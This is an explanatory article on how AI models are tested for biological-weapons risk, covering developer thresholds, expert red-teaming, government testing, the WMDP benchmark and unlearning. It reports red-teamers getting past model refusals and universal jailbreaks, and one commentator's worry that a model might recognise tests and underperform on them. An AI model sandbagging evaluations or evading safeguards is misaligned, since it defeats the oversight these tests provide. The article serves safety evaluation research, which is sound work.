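# AI biological-risk evaluations and human uplift studies since the first developer capability thresholds

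## What the capability thresholds said and what they required someone to measure

AI biological-risk evaluations test whether an AI model could help a person make or use a biological weapon. Most of them test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can answer questions about laboratory work, and much of what helps a student plan a vaccine experiment could also help someone trying to cause harm. The tests took on a formal role in 2023, when AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

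Under a safety framework, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place before releasing it or, in some cases, before training it further. X is the capability threshold. For biological weapons, Y usually means protection against misuse (training the model to refuse, software that screens conversations) and security against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. A developer can apply the rule only if it can tell whether its model can do X, so each framework created an immediate need to measure that capability.

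Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set the first developer capability thresholds. The company based its "AI safety levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, and promised to pause training or withhold a release if its models reached the next level before the safeguards for that level were in place. OpenAI published its own thresholds in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

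Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary mitigations in place. Some developers had made voluntary pledges to the White House in July 2023, but the Seoul commitments extended the framework model to firms that had no framework. Before then, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, the non-profit that introduced the responsible-scaling format. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks by early 2026.

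### The biological thresholds in each developer's terms

Under Anthropic's 2023 threshold, a model would reach level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it expected the added risk to come first from non-state attackers, such as terrorist groups. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline so that developers could not use a rival's dangerous model to excuse their own.

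Anthropic had no finished test for this threshold. In an appendix, it listed the remaining work in order: describe who might attempt an attack and how, decide which gains in capability would make the danger unacceptable, and find measurable signs of those gains. It acknowledged disagreement at every stage, including over "what increase in risk is meaningful". The company gave no number for biology, though it did for the other danger at level 3, a model able to copy itself and act on its own. That number was success on half of a set of tasks, and the company printed five sample tasks.

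A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) instead defined the threshold by the kind of person a model could help. The threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. It compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The comparison assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

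Even here the wording wavers. The summary of the threshold covers getting a weapon *and* deploying it, while the detailed definition in the appendix has "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A study of a single stage could bear directly on the appendix version and would fall well short of the summary. In footnotes Anthropic conceded that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, so it kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) renamed this threshold CBRN-3 and put CBRN-4 above it, for a model that could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. (In 2026 the company redrew its lines again, around whether the weapon is novel, as Williams and Freund describe.)

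OpenAI began with a ladder. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) CBRN risk had four grades, and what moved a model up was mainly the falling expertise of the person it could help:

- Low meant help about as useful as textbooks and search engines.
- At Medium, the model meaningfully improved the assistance available to existing experts working on a known threat.
- At High, it did so for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, or it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat.
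- Critical covered help for anyone at all, an expert's development of a highly dangerous novel threat, and a model that could run the whole process through connected equipment without a human.

OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

A mock scorecard in the same document shows what kind of test OpenAI had in mind. Two of its entries described biologists with post-doctoral experience and undergraduates with some coursework writing plans for creating a threat, using either a search engine alone or a search engine plus a GPT model. The plans were to be compared for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and OpenAI printed "X%" in place of results. It gave a sample cut-off for cybersecurity, a more than twofold saving of time on key tasks, but nothing comparable for biology. It called all its estimates of levels and thresholds speculative.

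OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels because, OpenAI said, they had played no part in how it ran the policy. High now means "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help the person would otherwise have lacked) that enables a "novice" to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. High now largely leaves out help for experts. The 2023 version rated help for an expert with any novel threat as High, whereas the 2025 version counts such help only if the novel threat is highly dangerous, and rates it Critical. Ordinary release decisions therefore came to depend on how novices perform.

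Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covered four domains: biosecurity, autonomy, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three developers belong, gives the wording of the second version, from February 2025. A model reaches the biosecurity level when it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Dual-use protocols are methods with both peaceful and harmful applications. This threshold defines the actor by resources, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's define the actor by training. These criteria can pick out different people, since a low-resourced actor might hold a doctorate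 and a novice might have plenty of money. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, still starts by identifying capability levels that call for added mitigation.

| Threshold | Whose ability | Compared with | Gain that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023, level 3 | Non-state attackers first | Search engines and textbooks | "Substantially" higher risk of catastrophe |
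| Anthropic, October 2024, CBRN | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly" helps |
| Anthropic, March 2025, CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes | No outside resource named | "Substantially" raises the programme's capabilities |
| OpenAI, December 2023, High | Anyone with basic training, or an expert with a novel threat | Existing resources such as textbooks and search engines | "Meaningfully improved assistance" for the person with basic training |
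| OpenAI, April 2025, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum | Low-resourced actor | None named | "Significantly" assists; "substantial increase" in ability |

### Who, compared with what, and how much

In its May 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum compared these thresholds with those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It found a shared core, which it called "non-expert uplift": whether a model gives people with little scientific expertise significantly more ability to make or use a biological threat than the other resources available to them. Uplift means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. The members agreed on what to measure but not on how to measure it.

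The thresholds describe different kinds of people. The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of testing help for low-skilled actors, and even then developers define "low-skilled" differently. Amazon's threshold concerns someone who is not a subject-matter expert, Meta's concerns small cells with low or moderate skill, and Microsoft grades its levels from a PhD-level expert down to a low-skilled actor. An engineering graduate who has never studied biology fits Anthropic's description well but may not have the "relevant" background in OpenAI's. The choice of volunteers therefore determines which developer's threshold a study informs, even if the researchers don't intend it to. State programmes are harder still to study because no researcher can enrol one as a comparison group, so evidence about CBRN-4 has to rely on expert judgement and substitutes for the real task.

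The Forum's members chose different baselines. Anthropic and OpenAI compared a model with what was available in a fixed year, while Amazon and Meta compared it with what is publicly available now. The Forum gave the case for each. If the baseline moves, available tools can improve every year and each new model will look like a small step beyond them, even as the absolute danger grows. A fixed year prevents that, but it may become too rigid as the wider world changes. Experimenters also cannot give a control group the internet of 2021. If the web has become more useful since then, the control group does better and the measured gain shrinks, even though the model helps just as much relative to 2021.

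Every framework describes the size of the gain with an adjective ("significant", "meaningful" or "material") instead of a number. The Forum acknowledged that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift is acceptable, that this makes companies difficult to compare, and that a common definition might be useful later. Two companies could therefore run the same study, get the same result and disagree about whether it crossed the threshold, without either breaking its own policy.

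Some thresholds also address whether a person could turn the help into a weapon. Amazon's requires that the person could "reliably" produce and deploy one, and Meta's that small cells can "consistently" carry out complex laboratory protocols. Other members left this out of their wording. The Forum cautioned that information may not be enough for someone who still lacks a laboratory and materials, so it recommended the shared threshold mainly as a prompt for more assessment or more safeguards.

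Testers must also try to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is, and a clumsy user gets less out of a model than a skilled one. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later draw out. Anthropic requires its researchers to show that, with the resources of a realistic attacker, they cannot get sufficiently useful results from a version of the model without safety training. If the company cannot show this, it acts as though the model has crossed the threshold. The policy can therefore require stronger safeguards because the available tests can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, even if nobody has shown that it is.

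### Uplift as a number

Researchers can express uplift as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the share of people who succeed at a task without the model and *p*₁ is the share who succeed with it. In an invented example, 10% of participants succeed with the internet alone and 20% succeed with the internet and a model. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2, so it is accurate to say either that the model helped an extra tenth of the participants or that it doubled the success rate.

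The difference, multiplied by the number of people who try, gives the number of extra successes, which in the example is ten for every hundred attempts. The ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. Because the difference equals *p*₀ × (ratio − 1), a large ratio adds few successes when *p*₀ is very small. The ratio is undefined when nobody in the control group succeeds, which is a real possibility on hard laboratory tasks. It also cannot exceed 1 / *p*₀, or 10 in the example, because no group can do better than 100%, so easier tasks leave less room for a large ratio. The adjectives in the frameworks do not specify which figure counts.

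With 20 people in each group, the invented result would be two successes against four, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Many studies score participants on a scale instead of recording only success or failure, which gets more information from each participant. But a ratio of scores means little unless a score of zero represents no ability at all.

### From cheap tests to realistic ones

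The available evidence ranges from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic, and nearly all of it relies on proxies, safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one on the assumption that ability at the two moves together. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score models, costs little and can be rerun on every new release, but it tests the model without a user. In red-teaming, experts probe a model to find out what harmful help it can give. They can ask follow-up questions, but the result depends on their judgement. In a written trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, a design called a randomized controlled trial, and graders mark the plans or answers. In a wet-lab trial, participants handle cells, liquids and other biological material themselves, which tests practical skill as well as knowledge but takes much more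 time and money. Anthropic had already raised the idea of comparing groups with and without a model in its 2023 policy, though as a possible check on a model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI accounted for the difference in cost in its 2025 framework, under which automated "Scalable Evaluations" run before every release that the policy covers, and "Deep Dives", which include expert red-teaming and wet-lab studies, follow when the company's internal Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. The Frontier Model Forum suggested benchmarks for hazardous knowledge, red-teaming for the ability to generate or judge ideas, and uplift studies for help to non-experts with troubleshooting. It advised developers to combine several of these methods, but said it remained unclear which combination would be enough to decide that a model had crossed a threshold.

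## Expert red-teaming: from conversations with specialists to structured pre-release assessments

OpenAI and Anthropic had specialists probe their models for biological risk before either had a safety framework. In expert red-teaming, a few people with advanced training question a model in typed conversations about what an attacker might want to know, and judge from their own knowledge whether its answers are correct and would be useful.

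They also need to agree on what would count as dangerous. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes starting by defining which kinds of information are dangerous, how someone would combine them, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. On this approach, a single alarming reply is weak evidence, because causing harm often takes many correct pieces of information in a row. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and a plan needs ten independent correct answers, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. An expert would notice the wrong answers and ask again, but a novice might not.

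Experts also have to learn how to get good answers out of a model, which is one reason Anthropic recommended a hundred hours or more of close work. OpenAI's specialists had the same difficulty with the GPT-4 base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the company had them concentrate on later versions.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation that tests models before release, has given a fuller account than most of how it reaches its judgements. For its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, three staff members with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in conversation with two pre-release versions, to learn how willing the model was to answer high-risk questions and how far its knowledge went. In one check, the model received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed experiments that largely matched a completed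 but unpublished study, so it could not simply have read the answer.

The three experts concluded from conversations like these that the model's habit of withholding practical detail probably made it less useful to novices, though it might still help experienced people. No novice took part, so the experts inferred the effect on novices from what the model held back. The model also declined so often in two of the experts' own specialities that they found it hard to tell how much it knew, which hindered the second aim.

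### The exercises of 2023

Three early exercises shaped the debate, all of them before Anthropic's framework of September 2023.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. More than 50 took part, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), but biological risk was only one of their fields, which ranged from law and education to cybersecurity. The weapons testing covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons together. Red-teamers put questions to both GPT-4 and search engines, and found that research with GPT-4 took less time, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to produce a weapon, since an attacker would still need equipment and controlled materials. It thought the model's information would be most useful to people without formal scientific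 training, because GPT-4 could gather public but hard-to-find facts and explain them clearly. The experts also got many answers that were too vague to use or contained errors, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

The hours saved are the closest that any of the three exercises came to measuring uplift, but they are a weak measure. OpenAI's section on weapons does not include the number of questions or of people who asked them. The testers were specialists, but the conclusion was about people with no training. A specialist who finishes a search sooner may also have learned only what the search engine would have provided.

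At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) studied non-scientists instead of experts in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* In a class exercise, three groups of three to four people without graduate training in the sciences spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. The paper is based on what the groups reported finding. The chatbots gave relevant answers at each stage, mostly without refusing, and the researchers judged that an expert would have pointed to much of the same material.

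In the paper's abstract, Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". They were more cautious in the body, where they acknowledged that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, although they attributed this mainly to how little the public knows about suitable agents. They also described the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous set of experiments. Nobody tried to make anything, and the students had already heard experts discuss the risk of deliberate pandemics. The exercise does show that the safety training of early 2023 did little to stop laypeople from holding such a conversation. The researchers recommended that outside specialists evaluate new models before the public gets access, which anticipated much of what followed. Two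 of the five authors, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, listed SecureBio among their affiliations.

Anthropic's account followed on 26 July 2023, days after the White House commitments. Over six months, the company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. They used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and learned how to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic found that its models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas studied but often in some, and that larger models did better. It judged that, compared with the internet alone, a model without safeguards could speed up someone trying to misuse biology and let them do things they otherwise could not. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected serious risk within two to three years.

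### What a few experts can establish

None of these exercises had a control group working without a model. Anthropic relied on its experts' estimate of how the model compared with the internet. The MIT students could also use search engines, so it is impossible to tell how much they would have learned without a model. The omission mattered because it was not yet known whether language models taught dual-use topics better than search engines did. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper from the same month as the MIT exercise, treated this as an open question.

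The results also depend heavily on who the testers are. OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen people with particular educational and professional backgrounds, mostly with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruiting probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI firms. Qualified people can also disagree about the same model. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that expert red-teaming of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced mixed conclusions, with some experts seeing improved knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation. With only a handful of specialists, evaluators have no good way to tell whether a different result reflects a change in the model or in the panel.

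Any one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a red team's successes are stronger evidence than its failures. An unproductive red-teaming exercise, especially a short one, therefore gives limited support to a developer's claim that its model is below a threshold.

Readers outside the company usually cannot check either kind of result. Anthropic called the details of its 2023 findings highly sensitive and shared them with governments and other laboratories rather than the public. This was a reasonable precaution, but the public cannot tell whether "sometimes" meant one answer in five or one in five hundred. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a more recent pilot, in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw new threat ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. OpenAI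 kept the specific findings within the testing group and published only an overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Outside readers have to rely on the two experts' word for this because they cannot examine the evidence.

The case for red-teaming is that it helps evaluators decide what to test next. OpenAI described its GPT-4 work as guessing where the risks were highest, testing that guess, adjusting it and repeating the process, and said explicitly that this was not a comprehensive evaluation. Anthropic ended its six months of work with more experiments to run than it had at the start. It singled out as very important an experiment measuring how much a model speeds someone up compared with a search engine. Similar experiments followed. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use either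 the internet or one of two versions of the model to answer questions it had designed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

This defence seems largely right about the 2023 exercises. Nobody could have written a sensible benchmark or trial without first learning which questions models answered well and where their answers failed. The defence is much weaker when a developer offers a red-team verdict as evidence about a threshold, because the developer is then using the exercise to judge whether a model has crossed that threshold, not just to identify questions to test.

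### Structured assessments before release

By 2026, open conversation had become one part of a larger assessment. In *2025 in Review*, a summary of SecureBio's work, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) described a shift over the previous year from "a set of bespoke projects into something closer to an ecosystem". An assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn is an example of the newer format.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that took 18 days. The testers received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, while OpenAI could still change the product. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November and received the final report on 13 November. The public release followed on 17 November.

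SecureBio tested the same underlying model in several safeguard configurations. One lacked the biological classifiers, the separate software that screens conversations. Another, which OpenAI never released, had neither those classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. Others had the full protections intended for the public. This addresses the problem refusals caused in the GPT-5.5 conversations, because testers can use the version without safeguards to measure what the model knows and the protected versions to measure what an ordinary user could get from it.

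The assessment combined four kinds of test:

- Question sets on biological knowledge and practical laboratory problems, with scores from PhD-level experts for comparison.
- Longer computer-based tasks that the model had to carry out by itself.
- Prompts that checked whether it refused hazardous requests and still answered harmless ones.
- Manual probing by SecureBio's virologists.

SecureBio found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in biological capability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology, an early version scored about 61%, about three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It improved modestly on a similar test about human pathogens but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. It still scored far above the median expert on all the knowledge tests. These scores exclude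 questions the model refused, so they reflect its knowledge rather than the help available to the public. SecureBio also reported a weakness in an early version's safeguards, which OpenAI corrected before release.

Repeating the same tests on each new model gives a phrase like "no step change" its meaning, and the experts of 2023 had no such series. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside reader of OpenAI's own results, reached a similar view in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He saw a slight fall on the biology tests for OpenAI's High threshold and a small net gain on those for Critical, though he worried that the model might recognise tests and underperform on them. A flat trend does not mean that capability is low, and OpenAI still classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capability.

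SecureBio has published rules for this work that address some of the older complaints. It asks for versions without safety filters, discloses which versions it received, chooses its own methods and declares any funding from the developer. It keeps some tasks private to check whether a model does suspiciously better on tasks that others have seen. Developers may remove confidential business information from its public reports but may not hide poor results. When SecureBio withholds hazardous material, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. Readers still have to trust the testers, but they know more about how the testing was done.

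Even a careful assessment describes a model at one moment. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now regularly reruns BioTIER, its test of refusals. In early November 2026, the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%.

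### Government testers

Governments can bring in specialists with security clearances, and they have tested many more models than they have discussed in public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, has evaluated frontier models since November of that year. It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. According to the report, AISI had by then studied more than 30 systems, using methods that included automated question sets, longer written tasks, expert red-teaming and human uplift studies.

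On AISI's private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first passed that score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than that, or roughly 61%. AISI also had models write laboratory protocols and scored them for feasibility on a ten-point scale. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute had a selection checked in a real laboratory, which gives the scores firmer support than expert opinion of the written answers alone.

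AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. For biological misuse, they needed ten minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Expert time is a rough measure because it depends on the expert, but it allows comparisons between models that a verdict such as "concerning" does not. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It cautioned that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether the answer is accurate or usable by a novice.

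AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks and presented its biology results as trends, without linking them to named models. Readers therefore cannot tell from the trends how a particular model performed, even though AISI also tests systems against developers' own thresholds. It is sometimes more specific about computer security, as in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

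The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other parts of government may take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to be done in classified settings. CAISI released no biology results with the announcement, so it adds nothing to the public evidence on what the models can do.

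## Multiple-choice tests that stand in for hazardous knowledge

A benchmark is easier to share and repeat than the judgement of a few red-teamers, but one that directly tested knowledge of biological weapons would be dangerous to publish. The questions that matter most to an attacker, with their correct answers, would be partial instructions, and an attacker could learn what to look up from the questions alone. Keeping the test secret avoids this but prevents outside researchers from checking the scores or using the test in their own work.

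*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), an indirect test of dangerous knowledge. Its questions cover closely related material but leave out the dangerous knowledge itself. The test works only if a model's knowledge of the related material rises and falls with its knowledge of the dangerous material.

### Choosing questions near the hazard

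WMDP has more than 50 authors, including Kevin Esvelt, who had taken part in the MIT classroom exercise. They came from organisations that included the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit), the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and MIT. The published version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 concern biology and the rest cybersecurity and chemistry. An earlier version had 4,157 questions.

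Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, which any biology degree covers, and the highest is information that would directly help someone build a weapon. WMDP draws on the middle level, which includes expert-level virology. The researchers looked for three kinds of question: precursors, which cover research that someone would have to understand before moving on to more dangerous work; neighbours, which cover safe material close to a sensitive topic; and components, which cover one part of what an attack would need.

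The question writers began with a threat model describing the stages an attacker would go through, from the first idea through design and construction to testing. They then wrote questions that might come up during those stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. They deliberately focused most of the biology questions on agents that can spread from person to person, and chose not to add material on how someone might release one.

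The WMDP team immediately dropped any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive. This was the right choice for a public test, but it means that WMDP has the least coverage of the most dangerous knowledge.

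Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions, which by this formula corresponds to knowing about 76% of the answers. The formula is rough, since a model with partial knowledge can rule out some options and guess among the others. Even after this correction, the format makes models look more capable than they would be in practice, because picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it unprompted, and an attacker would have no list of options to give the model.

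### Measuring whether a model has forgotten

Li and colleagues also built WMDP to test "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps everything else. If unlearning succeeded, a user who got past the model's refusals still couldn't obtain that knowledge, which refusal training alone leaves in the model.

The authors' own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It uses two collections of text. One consists of the research papers behind the biology questions, though not the questions themselves, and the other of ordinary encyclopaedia articles. Training then reduces the sum

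*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain).

The first term is the squared distance between the model's activations on the hazardous papers and a fixed, random and usually very large target. As that distance shrinks, the activations turn into noise that later parts of the model cannot use. The second term is the squared distance between the altered and original models' activations on the harmless articles. Keeping this distance small preserves general ability, and *α* sets the weight of this term.

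Li and colleagues tried RMU on three models with openly available weights. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects that has its own virology questions. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
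| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The models' biology scores fell most of the way to chance, while their general knowledge scores dropped by only one or two points. But the models also lost much of their introductory virology, which is useful to medical students but of little use to an attacker, and two of the three scored at about chance on it. The researchers acknowledged that the method removes too much knowledge.

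It is less clear whether the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the altered models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that quickly got past the original Yi-34B's refusals also failed on the unlearned version, though they tried it on only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. But when they trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity texts, its cybersecurity score recovered. They conceded that RMU, which changes only three of a model's layers, may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

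They did not run that retraining test on biology, but there is no obvious reason to expect a better result there. The weakness is serious for open models, which anyone can download and train further. It matters less for a company that keeps its model's weights private, because the company can apply unlearning as the last step before release.

Researchers still use WMDP in this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) introduces a newer method and reports lower biology and cybersecurity scores than RMU on two small models, with slightly better general knowledge. It again measures forgetting by accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. A lower score is an improvement by that measure, but it does not show whether the knowledge was deleted or hidden, a distinction that was central to the retraining result.

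### Ruling risk out and establishing it

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

A low score on a knowledge test can be fairly good evidence that a model is harmless, even if a high score is poor evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 models could give dangerous help, and that 19 of those 20 score high on the test, as do 48 of the 80 harmless models. A model with a high score then has a 19 in 67 chance of being dangerous, or about 28%, which is not much more than the 20% chance before the test. A model with a low score has a 1 in 33 chance, or about 3%.

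A low score is reassuring only under conditions that may not hold. The questions must cover the knowledge that matters, which the filtering makes uncertain, elicitation must be thorough, and the model must be unable to look up what it doesn't know. Li and colleagues tested models without tools, but a model connected to a search engine can make up for gaps in its knowledge, so a low score on a closed-book test is weaker evidence about a product that can browse the web.

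Readers need to know how a developer ran a test before they can rely on its result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a common reporting standard. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, yet each included useful details that the other two left out.

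G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, uses WMDP in a way that suits these limits. Its safety framework set the threshold at helping someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helping to design a novel and much more damaging one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which G42 lists the WMDP biology questions among its "preliminary evaluations". G42's in-depth evaluations compare models with experts on questions about weapons development and, "more ambitiously", would have people attempt safe laboratory work with and without a model. A developer could reasonably skip these more expensive evaluations if a model scores low on WMDP, but would have reason to run them if it scores high.

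### What remains once models score high

When WMDP appeared, GPT-4 was already a year old and left fewer than 18 points to gain on the biology questions. By the spring of 2025, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) had reported signs of saturation on those questions. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them or rule out risk.

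In the example above, the test is saturated once all 80 harmless models score high along with the 20 dangerous ones. A high score then leaves the chance of danger at 20%, the same as before the test, and no model gets the low score that would have been informative. However, a developer whose model scores near the top can no longer argue that the model is safe because it doesn't know enough biology. Models trained after the questions were published in March 2024 may also have seen them, in which case part of a high score comes from memory of the test.

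An average can also hide individual questions that still separate strong models from weak ones. At RAND, a policy research organisation, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for these with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

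*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. With *a* set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right, and a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance. On a question four units too easy for the first model, the two chances are about 98% and 99%, so the answers reveal almost nothing about which model is better.

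Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative in this sense, but that a set of harder ones still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", so models were still improving at biology after the older averages flattened out. The relevance of these tasks to risk is unproven, because the method can show that a task is hard and that newer models do better on it, but not that success on it makes anyone more dangerous. Several of the same researchers had worked on RAND's *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025).

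### A benchmark for bacterial threats

Another response to saturation is to write questions aimed more directly at uplift. The firm Nemesys Insights, working with Frontier Design Group, did this for bacteria by creating the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. WMDP covers bacteria less fully because it focuses on agents that could cause a pandemic. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's underlying structure, the Task-Query Architecture. Every prompt links to a place in that structure, so evaluators can see which parts of the path to an attack a model helps with most, instead of getting a single average.

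In the second paper of the series, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe how they found the prompts. They collected over 7,000 candidates by writing some from web material, drawing others from red-teaming and taking more from existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, judged whether each remaining prompt was diagnostic of uplift, and checked for quality, which left 1,010. The uplift check is the main difference from WMDP. A question close to a hazard can still be useless for measuring uplift if anyone can find the answer online in a minute, and WMDP's selection rules do not specifically exclude such questions.

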